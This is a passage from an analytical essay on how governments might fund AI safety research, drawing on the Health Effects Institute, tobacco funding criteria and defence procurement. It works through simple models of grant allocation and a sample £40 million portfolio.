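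The balance between the sponsors has shifted too. EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) records a grant of $25 million for 2015 to 2020. In the year to June 2025, the EPA's grants for air pollution research fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million, while industry gave about $5.3 million in both years. The EPA also paid $5.1 million for separate research on energy, so it remained the largest funder overall. But if its air pollution grants keep falling, that programme will depend increasingly on industry.

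In *Criteria for evaluating tobacco control research funding programs*, Cohen, Zeller and colleagues, one of whom worked at the institute, used it as a model to examine whether tobacco companies could ever fund credible research. Their eight criteria include open competition, freedom to publish, a research agenda set independently of industry, and little publicity value for the companies. They applied the criteria to four arrangements: a tax or licence fee, court-ordered payments, voluntary payments through an independent body, and direct payments to universities. They judged the tax or fee and the court-ordered payments most acceptable but hardest to bring about, and direct payments least acceptable but easiest.

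The independent body came in between. Companies can stop funding it if they dislike the results, though five-year agreements reduce the risk. A separate legal identity also doesn't guarantee independence. Cohen (2021), in *The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*, concluded that a foundation funded by the tobacco company Philip Morris International did not meet the criteria, and urged researchers to refuse its money. By the same standards, the AI Safety Fund became less independent when the companies' association took it over.

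Car makers were legally required to test their emissions, so the institute offered them a better way to meet that requirement. An AI version would probably need a similar requirement, or a compulsory fee like the tobacco tax that has long paid for research in California.

### Spread and scale

Reserved shares, caps and lotteries all tend to spread money more widely, which can leave each project with too little. Suppose a fund has £16 million and four possible lines of research, and each line yields the square root of the money it receives, in millions of pounds, so that four times the money yields only twice the results. Putting everything into one line yields √16 = 4 units of results, while putting £4 million into each of the four yields 4 × √4 = 8 units.

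The gain comes from having four lines of research rather than four recipients. If four organisations each received £4 million and all did the same work, the fund would still be spending £16 million on one line and would get about 4 units.

Suppose one of the lines needs £10 million before it yields anything. An even split wastes the £4 million spent on that line, and the total falls to 6 units. The best alternative depends on what the £10 million is for. If it is a minimum size, a project with £10 million yields √10 units. If it pays for equipment that yields nothing by itself, only the money above £10 million produces results.

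| Money for the expensive line | Money for each of the other three | Total if £10m is a minimum size | Total if the first £10m buys equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| £4m | £4m | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| None | £5.33m | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| £10m | £2m | 7.4 | 4.2 |
| £11.5m | £1.5m | 7.1 | 4.9 |

In the first case, the fund should give the expensive line exactly £10 million. In the second, it should drop that line unless the line's results are worth at least 2.2 times as much as the others'. The even split is never the best choice. If the budget is less than about £13.3 million, the fund should drop the expensive line in both cases.

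Real funders have to guess these thresholds, and the thresholds can move, as ARIA found before it cancelled its £18 million award.

### The case for paying incumbents

A company that builds advanced AI models already has the engineers, computers and newest models needed for expensive research, so it can start at once, while a university has to recruit. The company can also put a successful method straight into a product that millions of people use. If a university discovers how to make chatbots flatter people less, the discovery has no effect on users until a developer adopts it.

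Experience in defence is less encouraging. Howell and colleagues found that as the largest US defence contractors merged, the quality of their innovation declined relative to the rest of the private sector, even though their profits and assets grew. Newcomers could also get their work into products, because the Air Force could buy from them instead. In 2024 it chose Anduril as one of two companies to go forward with a new combat drone, ahead of Boeing and Lockheed Martin. A safety funder can't install a new method in a company's chatbot, so on this point the case for funding incumbents is stronger in AI than in defence.

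However, a grant to an established company may replace money the company would have spent anyway. If a company receives £10 million and cuts its own spending on the same research by £6 million, the public gets only £4 million of extra research. The company can then spend that £6 million on something else, such as making its models more powerful.

Studies of research subsidies disagree about how large d is. Howell and colleagues cite several of them. Scott Wallsten (2000) found that awards from the US small-business programme replaced firms' own research spending dollar for dollar. Saul Lach (2002) found that Israeli subsidies greatly increased small firms' own spending but had no clear effect on large firms' spending. Santoleri and colleagues (2022) found that European grants to small firms strongly increased investment and patenting. Belenzon and Cioaca (2021) found that US government research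 contracts led companies to spend more of their own money, because a successful project might lead to a sale without competition.

Subsidies therefore seem most likely to add research when the firm is short of money or hopes to sell the result to the government. A large AI developer is not short of money in the way a start-up is, and few safety grants lead to a sale. Such a developer would probably use a grant to replace more of its own spending than most firms in these studies did, though none of the studies measured safety research.

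Cohen and colleagues also report an objection of principle from their co-author Thomas Eissenberg, who argues that tobacco companies should pay for tests of their own products because public money would subsidise the industry. This argument applies well to the tests an AI company needs before it can release a model, but less well to research that might reduce sales, such as a study of dependence on the company's chatbot, because the company has little reason to fund it.

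Some funders ask recipients to match the grant. The new US awards of up to $30 million require an equal amount from new private capital or other government programmes. Matching makes a company share the cost, but the company may count money it had already planned to spend. Comparing its safety budget before and after the grant would be a better check on whether it spent more, provided the company did not relabel ordinary product testing as safety research.

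### A sample portfolio

Suppose a government has £40 million for research on the safety of AI models before and after their release. The allocation below is one reasonable way to divide it.

| Part | Amount | Who may apply | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open call | £12m | Anyone | Lottery among the middling proposals, with one entry per team |
| Specified call on harm to users | £10m | Teams that include a university or hospital and an organisation with records of use | Each does at least 30% of the work, and all may publish |
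| One large project | £10m | Anyone, including AI developers | A company pays half, and reviewers can stop the project after a year |
| Newcomers | £3m | Lead researchers with no earlier award from the fund | No credit for the number of past papers |
| Computing and secure access to data | £2m | All recipients | An independent board decides who gets access |
| Selection, review and evaluation | £3m | Organisations that will not apply for the other parts | They publish the scores and the results |

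The portfolio has no quota for companies or universities, because their published work differs too little for a quota to change the topics much. Instead, the specified call reserves a quarter of the money for research on harm to users.

The large project is the most doubtful part. By the square-root rule, its £10 million would yield √10, or about 3.2 units. If the open call could find ten more good lines of research at £1 million each, the same money would yield 10 units, so each unit from the large project would have to be worth more than three times as much to match that. But good new lines may be scarce. If the open call could only give more money to 12 lines that already had £1 million each, the £10 million would yield about 4.2 units, and each unit from the large project would need to be worth only about 1.3 times as much.

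The size of the grant should also depend on what the developer would do without it. If the developer would have paid for the whole project itself, the fund should pay nothing. If it would have spent £5 million on a project that needs £10 million, the matching rule works well, because £5 million of public money makes the project possible and the other £5 million can go to the open call.

The specified call depends on companies' willingness to share their records. If they refuse, the teams could ask volunteers to donate their own chatbot conversations, but this would take longer and produce a less representative sample. The £2 million for computing and data assumes that many projects run experiments. If most of the winners are mathematicians and economists, some of that money would be better spent on salaries. The £3 million for administration is optimistic. At the Health Effects Institute's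 rate of 32 cents per dollar, selecting, managing and reviewing £37 million of work would cost nearly £12 million, though a larger fund should be able to do it more cheaply.

A quota would make more sense if companies and universities proposed very different work under the same call. Suppose universities would spend 40% of their awards from the open call on research into harm to users, and companies 10%. Moving £6 million from companies to universities would then add £1.8 million of such research. The published scores and results would show whether the difference was close to that large.
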